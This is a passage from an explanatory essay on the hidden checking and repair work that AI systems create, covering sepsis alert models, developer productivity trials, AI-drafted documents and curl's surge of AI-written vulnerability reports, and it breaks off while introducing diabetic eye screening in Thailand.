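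A prediction program turns data from a patient's electronic record, such as blood pressure and laboratory results, into a score. When the score crosses a threshold the hospital has chosen, the program alerts staff, who then have to respond. In SCREEN, a large trial of sepsis alerts in Saudi Arabia, each alert went to the bedside nurse, the charge nurse and the medical team. The trial's protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, required both the bedside nurse and a doctor to acknowledge each alert in the record. According to NEJM Journal Watch, a digest of medical research, staff then had to assess the patient, decide whether to order tests or treatment, and document what they had done.

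Sorting true alerts from false ones is verification work, and a false alert can take as long to check as a true one. Nurses do much of this work. Limongi (2026), in *Deciding with the machine*, points out that nurses receive most of the signals from such systems but are the least involved in designing them.

### How many alerts are true

Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis whom the program flags, and specificity is the share of patients without sepsis whom it does not flag. A nurse answering an alert needs a different measure, the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged patients who have sepsis. It depends on how common sepsis is, as well as on sensitivity and specificity.

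Take a program with 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and use it in two hospitals with 1,000 patients each.

| | 50 patients have sepsis | 20 patients have sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 30 | 12 |
| False alerts | 95 | 98 |
| Missed cases | 20 | 8 |
| Positive predictive value | 24% | 11% |
| Alerts per true case | about 4 | about 9 |

The program is equally good in both hospitals, but staff in the second do more than twice as much checking for each true case they find. If a check takes ten minutes, they spend about 92 minutes on checks per true case, compared with 42 minutes in the first hospital.

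False alerts outnumber true ones because most patients don't have sepsis. For the same reason, a small gain in specificity can save a lot of work. In the first hospital, raising specificity from 90% to 95% would halve the false alerts and lift the positive predictive value to 39%. Raising sensitivity from 60% to 80% would find ten more patients with sepsis, but would lift the positive predictive value to only 30%.

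### Moving the threshold

A hospital can reduce false alerts without changing the program by raising the alert threshold, but it will then miss more cases. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues measured this trade-off at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the northeastern United States, in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026). They tested the current version of a sepsis model from Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to more than half of American hospitals. For nearly six months in 2024, the model scored patients without showing staff the results. The study covered 198,494 hospital visits, 2.9% of which involved sepsis.

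| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases flagged | 60% | 82% |
| Positive predictive value | 20% | 11% |
| Visits flagged (calculated) | about 17,500 | about 42,100 |
| Checks per true case | 5 | 8.7 |

With the lower threshold, staff find about 1,300 more cases but have to check about 24,600 more patients. That is about 19 checks for each additional case, more than twice the average of 8.7. The extra checks may still be worthwhile, since each may take only minutes and Dutta and colleagues cite evidence linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. But a hospital can use the lower threshold only if it has staff free to do the checks.

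The positive predictive value stayed below 50% at every threshold, even at very high scores that few patients ever reached, so an alert was more likely to be false than true.

### Epic's first sepsis model

The first version of the model, which Epic released in 2018, was much worse. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it before anyone had evaluated it adequately. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays.

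Their main measure of accuracy was the chance that a patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. The model flagged 18% of stays and still missed 67% of sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so even if staff responded only to each patient's first alert, they would have had to evaluate eight patients to find one with sepsis.

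Many of the true alerts were also of little use, because doctors had already begun treatment. Of the 6,971 hospital stays the model flagged, only 183, or one in 38, involved a patient with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, traced the gap between the two accuracy figures to how Epic defined sepsis. The company identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned partly to predict what doctors had already noticed. Singh did not think Epic had made an error in its analysis, but he thought its definition was of little use at the bedside.

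Epic replied that a higher threshold, with fewer false positives, would suit doctors and nurses, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The change would have reduced the checking, but the model already missed two-thirds of cases and would have missed even more. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* found that Epic's prediction models, including those for conditions other than sepsis, generally performed worse in outside tests than in the company's own.

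### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022, trained on a clinical definition of sepsis, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients' records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems that had retrained it. The new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on the measure where the first had scored 0.63 in Michigan. These scores were in line with Epic's own figures, unlike the first version's. The new version also outperformed the old one at every site. Rivals such as TREWS, COMPOSER and Duke University's Sepsis Watch have even higher reported accuracy.

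The improvement reduced the checking but did not end it. With the threshold at each site set to catch 60% of cases, the old model's positive predictive value ranged from 7% to 14%. The new model's was about twice as high:

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Specificity | Positive predictive value | Threshold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 83% | 13% | 14 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 88% | 26% | 29 |
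| Emory, Atlanta | 3.5% | 94% | 25% | 37 |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 96% | 20% | 35 |

A larger share of alerts were true at MetroHealth than at Michigan, even though sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth. This was because the model wrongly flagged only 4% of MetroHealth's patients without sepsis, compared with 17% of Michigan's. The researchers suggest that sepsis is easier to predict in people who arrive with it than in those who develop it in hospital, whose cases tend to be more complicated. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across hospitals, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far more or far fewer alerts than it expected.

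The model cannot give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the 60% figure excludes anyone who developed sepsis before then. At Michigan, this removed 30% of the cases. The model therefore gave advance warning of at most 42% of all sepsis there.

These figures also count each patient once, whereas the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. When Wong and colleagues judged each score separately, they found that staff would have had to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap at three hospitals around Boston, which used the model without retraining it. There were six false alerts for every true one when counted by patient, and 24 when counted by score.

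Counting by score somewhat overstates the number of false alerts, since it treats a warning as false if sepsis develops after the chosen window. Counting by patient understates the burden on staff, because a patient who sets off five false alerts in a shift interrupts the nurse five times, even though the patient is counted once. A hospital deciding how many staff it needs should ask for both counts.

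### Alert fatigue

Staff who receive many false alerts may develop alert fatigue and start to ignore alerts, or check them late and carelessly. Alert fatigue develops around a machine that is usually wrong, but it can lead someone to miss a real emergency, just as complacency can when a machine is nearly always right. Ignoring alerts is partly reasonable, since a nurse who dismissed every alert from Epic's first model unread would have been right about seven times out of eight.

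The developers of TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, wrote that users of most systems respond to only 6% to 45% of alerts, according to Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals*. Karin Molander, an emergency physician who chairs the Sepsis Alliance, told Scientific American that false alarms were leading staff to turn off some programs' alerts without acknowledging them.

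A low response rate may have causes other than fatigue, since a doctor who is already treating a patient for sepsis has nothing to gain from answering an alert about it. The rate can also be much higher, as with TREWS, where clinicians evaluated almost 90% of alerts, more than half of them within an hour. In the SCREEN trial, where staff had to acknowledge alerts, nurses did so for 73% of flagged patients and doctors for 72%. Acknowledging an alert takes only a click, though, so these two figures are little evidence of how carefully anyone examined the patient.

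The number of alerts can also jump when staff are least able to cope. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused Epic's sepsis alerts because nurses reported too many of them. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* offers two explanations. The model may have become less accurate because the patients had changed, or the alerts may have been accurate but too numerous for an overstretched hospital to handle. The second would resemble the overload of Waymo's control rooms during the San Francisco blackout.

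A common remedy is to silence further alerts about a patient for some hours after the first. Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence and found that it greatly reduced the number of alerts, although most of the remaining ones were still false. More seriously, Tuttle and colleagues found that silencing the model can hide a later true alert, because patients who eventually develop sepsis often set off a false one early on. With an eight-hour silence, the model's accuracy score by individual prediction fell from 0.62 to 0.53, little better than guessing.

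### When nurses believe a wrong prediction

Staff who pay attention to every prediction still have to tell the good ones from the bad. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) is the researchers' own account of an experiment, published in *npj Digital Medicine* the same year, that tested whether nurses can do this. In the experiment, 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. Participants did well if they gave high ratings to patients who were heading for an emergency and low ratings to the others.

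The participants worked with four kinds of display:

- the patient's data without any AI;
- the data with the AI's estimate, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention;
- the data with AI annotations marking the relevant signs;
- the data with both the percentage and the annotations.

When the AI's predictions were most accurate, participants were 53% to 67% better at distinguishing emergencies from other cases than they were without AI. When the predictions were most misleading, they were 96% to 120% worse. Suppose that without AI, participants rate emergencies three points higher than other cases on average. The best predictions would widen that gap to about five points. The worst would nearly eliminate it or reverse it, and if it reversed, participants would worry more about safe patients than about emergencies.

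The nurses did not reliably recognise when the AI's prediction was wrong, even though some of the cases that misled it were ones they handled easily by themselves. Adding annotations to the percentage did not help, and annotations shown alone had a similar but weaker effect. The nurses behaved differently from the radiologists who gave CheXpert's evidence too little weight, so a hospital cannot assume that its staff will trust an AI too little.

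Nearly all the participants were students, and experienced nurses might be better at resisting a bad prediction. The researchers write that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes, but the experiment included only a dozen licensed nurses, too few to settle the matter. The figures also describe the extremes of AI performance, not a typical shift. If every prediction were as good or as bad as those extremes, the AI would have to be right about six or seven times in ten before nurses did better on average with it than without it. Even then, the average would not show which patients were put in danger by a confident "low risk" prediction.

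### Whether alerts reduce deaths

A hospital might accept eight or even 20 checks to find one case if the alerts prevent deaths, as several programmes appear to have done. In a study of TREWS at five hospitals, patients with sepsis were 3.3 percentage points less likely to die if clinicians acted on the alert within three hours, *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports. Deaths from sepsis fell by 1.9 points when COMPOSER, which sends its alerts to nurses, came into use in emergency care, according to *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine*. *Digital innovation in healthcare* examined the records of 718,000 English patients and found that, after allowing for existing trends, mortality fell significantly in two of the three hospital trusts that had introduced sepsis screening tools.

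The most recent report concerns another Epic model, which predicts whether a patient is deteriorating. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarises a study by Nahass and colleagues of a system that used the model's score to call a hospital's emergency team automatically. Fewer patients died, and the team received more calls.

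All of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Every patient in the TREWS comparison had an alert, so the study cannot show what would have happened without the program. Clinicians may also act fastest when the infection is obvious and treatable, and such patients are more likely to survive anyway. A lower death rate after a hospital introduces alerts can reflect other improvements in care made at the same time, or a tendency to diagnose milder cases.

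Randomised trials are better protected against these errors, and they show fairly clearly that alerts speed up treatment. In a Thai trial described by *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, the share of sepsis patients who received antibiotics within an hour rose from 60% to 68%. The evidence that alerts reduce deaths is weaker. *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care* reports a trial that randomly assigned 1,377 patients to have their clinicians paged or not. Paging improved care, but 8.4% of the patients whose clinicians were paged died, compared with 8.3% of the others. The trial was too small to rule out a benefit.

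SCREEN, which Arabi and colleagues published in 2025, was much larger, with 60,055 patients in five hospitals. The researchers switched on the alerts for one group of wards after another, in random order, while the same software ran silently on the wards still waiting. According to Critical Care Reviews, a site that appraises intensive care trials, 3.2% of patients on wards with alerts died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 3.1% on the others. After statistical adjustment, however, the risk of death was 15% lower with alerts (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%).

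The results needed adjustment because more wards had alerts later in the trial, when the pandemic had changed who was in hospital. At admission, 11.8% of patients on the alert wards had COVID-19, compared with 5.2% on the others, and more of those on the alert wards had weakened immune systems. The alerts could plausibly have helped a sicker group do as well as a healthier one. But the benefit appears only after adjustment, so it depends on the statistical model having allowed correctly for everything that changed between 2019 and 2021.

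If the estimate is right, the alerts were a very good use of staff time. The estimate works out to one death avoided for every 206 patients screened, or about 143 in all. About 4,300 patients on the alert wards set off an alert, so staff responded to about 30 patients for each death avoided.

That is a large effect for such modest changes in treatment. Compared with flagged patients on the silent wards, about 330 more received intravenous fluids within 12 hours and about 370 more received new antibiotics during their stay. Even if these were all different people, the extra treatment would have had to save one in five of them to explain the effect, unless the alerts also helped in other ways, such as closer observation. There were signs of harm too. After adjustment, patients on the alert wards had higher odds of a resuscitation call, of starting dialysis and of catching *Clostridioides difficile*,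 a bowel infection that antibiotics can bring on, but they needed drugs to support their blood pressure less often.

SCREEN is therefore encouraging about alerts in general, though not conclusive. Its software used a simple rule that sent an alert when a patient had two of three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. SCREEN therefore didn't test AI. Replacing such a rule with a learned model would be justified only if the model saved more lives or caused fewer false alerts. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using Epic's revised model. Wong and colleagues and Dutta and colleagues tested how well it predicts sepsis, but neither study measured whether using it reduces deaths.

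## Checking and repairing what generative AI produces

A nurse who answers a sepsis alert has to decide whether the patient has sepsis. Users of generative AI, which writes text or computer code on request, have a much vaguer task. A ten-page briefing might contain no errors or several, such as a wrong date, an invented source or a missing warning.

Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, explains in the Kansas Press Association's *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026) how checking something differs from making it. People generally know when something they are making is finished, or at least good enough, but when they check something they don't know whether it contains an error, where the error might be or what it would look like, so it isn't obvious when to stop. An executive assistant told Feigh that she drafts itineraries and briefings with AI but has caught enough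 problems that she now sets aside time to check them thoroughly. If she had planned a trip herself, she would know which flight times she had confirmed and which she had guessed, but they all look the same in the AI's itinerary.

Feigh cites several findings that help explain why AI output is hard to check and repair. A meta-analysis of 86 studies showed that people remember what they produced themselves far better than what they only read. Readers also tend to believe text that is easy to read, and generative AI writes smoothly whether or not it is right. In one study, seeing the AI's reasoning helped people catch mistakes on easy questions but not on hard ones. In another, people who had found a mistake were less likely to fix it if the repair looked like a lot of work. Rare errors are also easy to miss, for much the same reasons that drivers miss rare hazards.

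None of this matters much to someone who planned to write the document anyway and wanted a starting point. The role mismatch appears when an organisation treats a drafting tool as a worker who delivers finished documents. Someone is still responsible for the result, so the person who used to write becomes an editor, often with the same job title and a shorter deadline. Feigh likens this to supervising "an extraordinarily fast and polished intern" who hands in good and bad work in the same confident voice. She also connects it to Woods's double bind, although an editor can spend time rewriting a poor answer, while the user of the machine expert could only accept or reject it.

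### The break-even rule

A drafting tool saves time only if

drafting + checking + (chance of error × repair time) < time to do the job oneself.

Suppose somebody can write a certain kind of report in 20 minutes. The table compares a report on a familiar subject, which is quick to check, with one on a subject where the writer has to look everything up.

| | Familiar subject | Unfamiliar subject |
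|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Checking | 6 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Chance of an error | 30% | 50% |
| Repair time, if there is an error | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Expected total | 11.5 minutes | 20.5 minutes |

The tool saves 8.5 minutes on the first report and adds half a minute to the second. It would look equally good at both in a demonstration, because each draft takes a minute to appear.

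The rule also gives the highest chance of error at which the tool is still worth using, which is 87% for the first report and 47% for the second. A tool that is usually wrong can therefore save time if its work is quick to check, but slow checking can make even a fairly accurate tool a waste of time.

Some people ask for a new draft instead of repairing a bad one. If each draft has the same chance of being wrong, they need an average of 1 ÷ (1 − chance of error) drafts, and they have to check every one. With this approach, the first report takes 10 minutes, slightly less than repairing by hand, but the second takes 26.

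All these figures assume that the checker finds every error. Suppose that on the familiar subject the checker misses one error in ten, and that each miss costs someone five hours later on. The expected cost of the misses is 9 minutes per report, which brings the total to just over 20 minutes, and the saving is gone. (People make mistakes in their own reports too, so a fair comparison would add the cost of those to the 20 minutes.)

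The rule adds up everyone's time, but the person who decides to use the tool may not do the checking. If the writer sends the second report to a colleague unchecked, the writer spends one minute on it and the colleague spends 19.5. The organisation loses half a minute overall, but the writer saves 19 minutes and appears to work 20 times faster because the colleague's time is hidden.

### Programmers with and without AI

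Researchers have measured programmers more than any other users of generative AI. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reported a randomised trial in which 96 Google engineers worked on one complex task. Those with AI took about 21% less time, though this estimate had a large uncertainty.

A trial the following year had the opposite result and became much better known. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced developers for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and reported the results in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The developers worked on large open-source projects that they had contributed to for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor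 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

Tasks took 19% longer when the developers were allowed to use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% cut, and machine learning experts a 38% cut.

The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. Recordings of their screens show that they spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output, or about 11 minutes on a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI and took 119 with it. Verification therefore took substantial time, but the developers also spent time writing prompts, waiting for output and apparently doing nothing.

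The break-even rule suggests that these people had so little to gain because they knew their projects well enough to do the tasks quickly themselves. The AI's drafts also often needed repair, because the projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards, many of them unwritten. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where they thought AI might well save a lot of time.

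The models in that trial are now very old. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) reports that tasks took those ten 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. Tasks took the 47 new developers 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more.

Both ranges include zero, but METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to join the study. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also discouraged people from joining. Developers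 who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

A blogger's reanalysis of the same data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), estimates the time saving at 6% overall, 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to help a lot, and 25% for the developer who gained most. Chance usually inflates the highest of several noisy estimates, so the 25% may be too high. None of these figures can include the tasks that developers held back.

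So the 19% slowdown is best read as history. I would be surprised if anyone reproduced it with current tools.

The finding that developers misjudge their own speed has held up better. METR still treats developers' reports of their own speedups as unreliable, which is a reason to be cautious about surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them.

Studies of programmers also disagree because they measure different things. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) found 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes in the research on AI coding assistants, while a typical study used only five. They conclude that the assistants can help, but that the evidence doesn't support a simple, universal answer.

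### More code than people can review

A trial that times the person writing the code can miss much of the work that code creates for others. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it joins the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer asked them in June 2025 to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year.

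They roughly managed it. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He and his colleagues attribute a roughly 1.5-fold increase to each developer's own use of AI. The rest came to all developers at the same time, and the data can't show how much of it AI caused. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces.

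Reviewing did not speed up to match. The company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them rose 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many. (Other research suggests that much of this work falls on the most experienced programmers.)

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
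| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These percentages understate the change because the total tripled. The number of requests that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The number that received a written comment rose by about two thirds, so people did more careful reviewing than before but covered a smaller share of the code.

The code did not obviously get worse. The share of requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is evidence that the company could manage with less human checking per change, at least for a while. It is weaker evidence about faults that take months to appear or code that becomes hard to maintain, because neither measure would detect them. He and colleagues claim only to have found no sudden drop in quality.

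AI-written requests also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval than other requests of similar size by the same developers, but they did not go through more rounds of revision. This time includes waiting, so reviewers may have needed longer to understand the requests, or the requests may have spent longer in a queue.

The company gave its developers AI tools without spending limits and had many new code repositories, where the gains were largest. In repositories from before 2022, the gain was about 12% and could have been due to chance. The researchers therefore consider their results closer to an upper bound than to an average.

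### Doctors' messages and notes

American doctors answer many messages that patients send through online portals, and some hospitals now give them AI drafts to edit. Garcia and colleagues (2024) studied 162 clinicians at Stanford for five weeks. The clinicians used about 20% of the drafts on average, and the time they spent on replies did not change, but they reported a lighter workload and less exhaustion. At the University of California San Diego, Tai-Seale and colleagues (2024) found that doctors with AI drafts spent 21.8% more time reading and sent replies that were 17.9% longer, with no change in the time they took to reply.

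Neither study was randomised, but the results make sense. Most replies are short, so reading a draft can take up much of the time it saves in typing. The doctor also has to read the patient's message, and often the record, with or without a draft.

Note-taking leaves more room to save time. An AI scribe listens to the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the note for the medical record. Lukac and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, to one of two scribes or to neither. Doctors with a program called Nabla spent 9.5% less time on notes than those without a scribe (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). Doctors with Microsoft's DAX spent 1.7% less, a difference that could have been due to chance.

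A 9.5% saving on a note that takes five minutes is less than half a minute. That average covers all the doctors' visits, but they used the scribes in only about a third of them, so they probably saved more when they did use one. They also reported that the scribes' notes occasionally contained clinically significant inaccuracies, so it wasn't safe to sign a note without reading it.

Doctors benefit from feeling less exhausted even if their work takes as long as before, but a hospital that plans to fit more patients into the day needs the work to take less time.

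### Work that lands on colleagues

In offices, the person who receives a poor AI draft often has to deal with its flaws. In the Harvard Business Review, Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues (2025) described "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to move a task forward. Of the 1,150 American desk workers they surveyed, 40% said they had received some in the past month. Recipients estimated that they spent an average of one hour and 56 minutes dealing with each instance.

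That is about six times the 20 minutes the colleague spends in the example, perhaps because people remember the worst cases more easily. The survey also came partly from BetterUp, which sells workplace coaching. But it does identify extra work for the recipient that a study of the sender's productivity would miss, because workslop looks like time saved to the sender.

In 2025 Shopify, which runs online shops, told employees that it expected all of them to use AI effectively. In September 2026 its chief executive, Tobi Lütke, complained that people were passing unreviewed AI output to their coworkers, according to *Shopify CEO Warns AI 'Slop Grenades' Shift Work To Coworkers* (Southern, 2026).

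The largest set of figures on office work comes from the Work AI Index, a survey of 6,000 people in the United States, Britain and Australia who work mainly on computers. Respondents said that AI saved them about 11 hours a week, but that they spent 6.4 hours a week making it usable (Glean, *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week*, 2026). Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable* attributes 2.3 of those 6.4 hours to supplying the AI with context, 2.2 to supervising its output and 1.7 to debugging its mistakes. Supplying context can mean finding the latest version of a file or explaining whether "Q3" refers to the calendar year or the company's financial year.

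Glean subtracts the 6.4 hours of upkeep from the 11 hours saved, which leaves 4.6 hours. Upkeep made up 37% of the time respondents spent with AI, and learning the tools and building agents took another 27%, or about 4.7 hours. If that time is also subtracted, no saving remains. But some respondents may have already allowed for all this when they estimated how much time AI saved them, in which case the net saving is closer to 11 hours. The survey data aren't enough to tell which reading is right, and METR's first trial showed that people can be wrong even about whether they are saving time.

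Three quarters of the respondents said AI made them more productive, but only 13% said it had significantly improved their organisation's performance. This could be because much of the work was moving from one employee to another, or because most employees had little idea how their organisation was performing.

The main complaint in the survey is that AI lacks context, a problem that Glean's software is meant to solve by connecting AI to a company's own documents. The survey's figures may still be roughly right.

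Glean reports that 69% of AI users admit to behaviour it associates with passing on work they have not properly checked. This figure is less alarming than it looks because it includes people who use tools their employer has not approved, which has nothing to do with checking. Two narrower figures are more informative: 41% sometimes deliver work they could not explain if asked, and 12% pass on output they believe is wrong.

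### The flood of reports at curl

Open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, cannot choose who sends them work. Curl is a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet, with an estimated 30 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and other connected devices. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, leads a small team that has to assess every report of a security flaw. For years the project paid rewards, called bug bounties, for genuine reports.

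During 2025, people hoping for a reward began sending large numbers of AI-written reports about flaws that did not exist. A report took almost no time to generate, but the team had to study the code to disprove it. LWN, a news site about Linux and open-source software, describes how Stenberg tried to stop these reports. He added a form that asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Shaming them in public worked somewhat better, but not well enough, and the project ended the bounty at the start of February 2026.

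The invented reports then practically disappeared, though probably not only because the bounty ended, since the models had also improved. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April, reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025, nearly all were written with AI, and most were very good. The team confirmed about 15% to 16% as security vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as before AI-written reports became common, and many more identified ordinary bugs. When Stenberg asked other maintainers, people from more than 20 projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, said they had seen the same change.

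This did not make the maintainers' work easier. According to Stenberg's weekly email of 18 May 2026, curl received 18 reports on one day that month, as many as it used to get in two months. Maintainers only have to refute a false report. Stenberg (2026) explains in *The pressure* that for a real vulnerability, someone has to verify the claim, judge its severity, write a patch, work out when the flaw first appeared, write a public advisory and discuss all of this with the reporter and the rest of the team.

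Better AI can reduce the share of work wasted on false reports while greatly increasing the total work. Suppose it takes an hour to dismiss a false report and eight hours to deal with a real problem. Thirty reports a month, three of them real, would take 51 hours. Sixty reports, 36 of them real, would take 312 hours. The hours are invented, but the proportion of real problems in the second case is about what curl saw in 2026.

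Stenberg wrote in May that he was working more than ever and that his wife had, for the first time, raised concerns about his hours. The curl team stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July. Stenberg called this "possibly our best project decision in a long while" (*All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, 2026), and at the end of the month he knew of no harm it had caused. In October, curl released fixes for 22 vulnerabilities at once, one of them serious.

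Since 26 October, the project has asked people to report minor vulnerabilities in public, so that outsiders can help assess and fix them. But this also lets attackers read about a flaw before most users have the fix.

In November, Anthropic scanned curl's code at the project's request and reported 45 vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the team agreed that five were vulnerabilities. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one had the problem backwards, so its proposed fix would have created the flaw it described. The AI had therefore found real bugs in 41 of 45 cases, but it was right to call them vulnerabilities only 11% of the time, about the same as Epic's revised sepsis model at its lower threshold. That rate was low partly because curl had recently become stricter about what it accepts as a vulnerability.

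Unlike workslop, most of this work is worth doing. The flaws were already in curl, and each fix makes billions of devices slightly safer. But users had never encountered many of the bugs, and the maintainers had to read each report, usually hundreds of lines long, to tell whether it mattered.

### When a test can do the checking

Many developers expect people to do less checking as models improve and automatic tests take over. This has partly happened already. Reports to curl now often include a small program that triggers the flaw, so a maintainer can run it and see whether the flaw is real. Stenberg says writing such a program used to be a really complicated part of a reporter's work.

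Tests can also make very large jobs feasible. In autumn 2026, somebody used AI agents to translate curl's 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust, another programming language, in a few weeks and for a reported $8,600. Stenberg points out that they could do this because curl has thorough documentation and thousands of test cases, which the agents could run until everything passed. The $8,600 doesn't include the decades people spent writing those tests. While the agents worked, curl's own developers fixed more than 200 further bugs, and the translation included none of those fixes.

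AI-written code can pass its tests and still need work. Becker and colleagues found early evidence that AI agents in 2025 could often get the core of a task right on the projects in their trial, but left out documentation or tests and broke the projects' style rules. Newer models do much better, and a program can easily check style rules. It is harder to write a test for whether a bug is serious, or whether a new feature is worth maintaining for ten years.

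Better models help even without tests, because fewer errors mean fewer repairs. Checking time falls only if people check less, and whether they should depends on what a missed error costs. Assuming that a check finds every error, it is worth doing when

checking time < chance of error × (cost of a missed error − repair time).

For a six-minute check and a 15-minute repair, the answer changes a great deal with the stakes.

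| Cost of a missed error | Skip the check if the chance of error is below |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 13% |
| 5 hours | 2% |
| 100 hours | 0.1% |

Better models will first free people from checking work where mistakes do little harm, such as internal summaries. Higher-stakes work can still need just as much checking, even after a model improves a great deal.

An organisation also has to know how likely errors are before it can decide to stop checking. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 2%, someone would have to check about 150 outputs and find no errors. For a rate below 0.1%, they would have to check about 3,000 and find none. They would have to start again if the tool or the work changed much.

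A computer can check what generative AI produces overnight if there is a test that is easy to run. No such test exists for an AI-drafted reply telling a patient that a symptom is nothing to worry about. The doctor has to look at the record and think about the patient, which takes as long with a draft as without one.

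## The work of fitting a system into a workplace

Even if an AI system were always right and nobody had to check its output, people would still have repair work to do. They would have to supply data in the form the system requires, explain its output to colleagues who never asked for it, handle the cases it refuses, and change the routines around it.

Elish and Watkins, in *Repairing Innovation* (2020), use the term in a study of a hospital's sepsis program. In their account, a new system disrupts workplace arrangements that people relied on, and someone has to mend them before the technology can work as intended. Walker (2024), in a presentation on health technology policy, describes this labour as necessary for such innovations to succeed, but often undervalued and unplanned.

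Some of the work of fitting a system into a workplace is physical. Fox and colleagues observed and interviewed waste workers at two sites. According to *Matched Starts, Divergent Objects* (2026), they used the term "patchwork" for the work that fills the gap between what an AI system is supposed to do and what it actually does. *Pseudo-Automation* (2024), a study of shop work, gives two examples: mopping up the water that an automatic floor cleaner leaves behind, and moving a bottle so that a recycling robot can pick it up, which may be necessary even if the robot recognises every bottle correctly.

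### Photographing eyes in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy, and eventually cause blindness. Doctors can prevent much of this blindness if they find the damage early enough. Thailand aims to screen 60% of its diabetic patients each year, but it had about 4.5 million of them and only 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). If those specialists did all the screening, each would have to assess retinal photographs from 13,500 patients a year.

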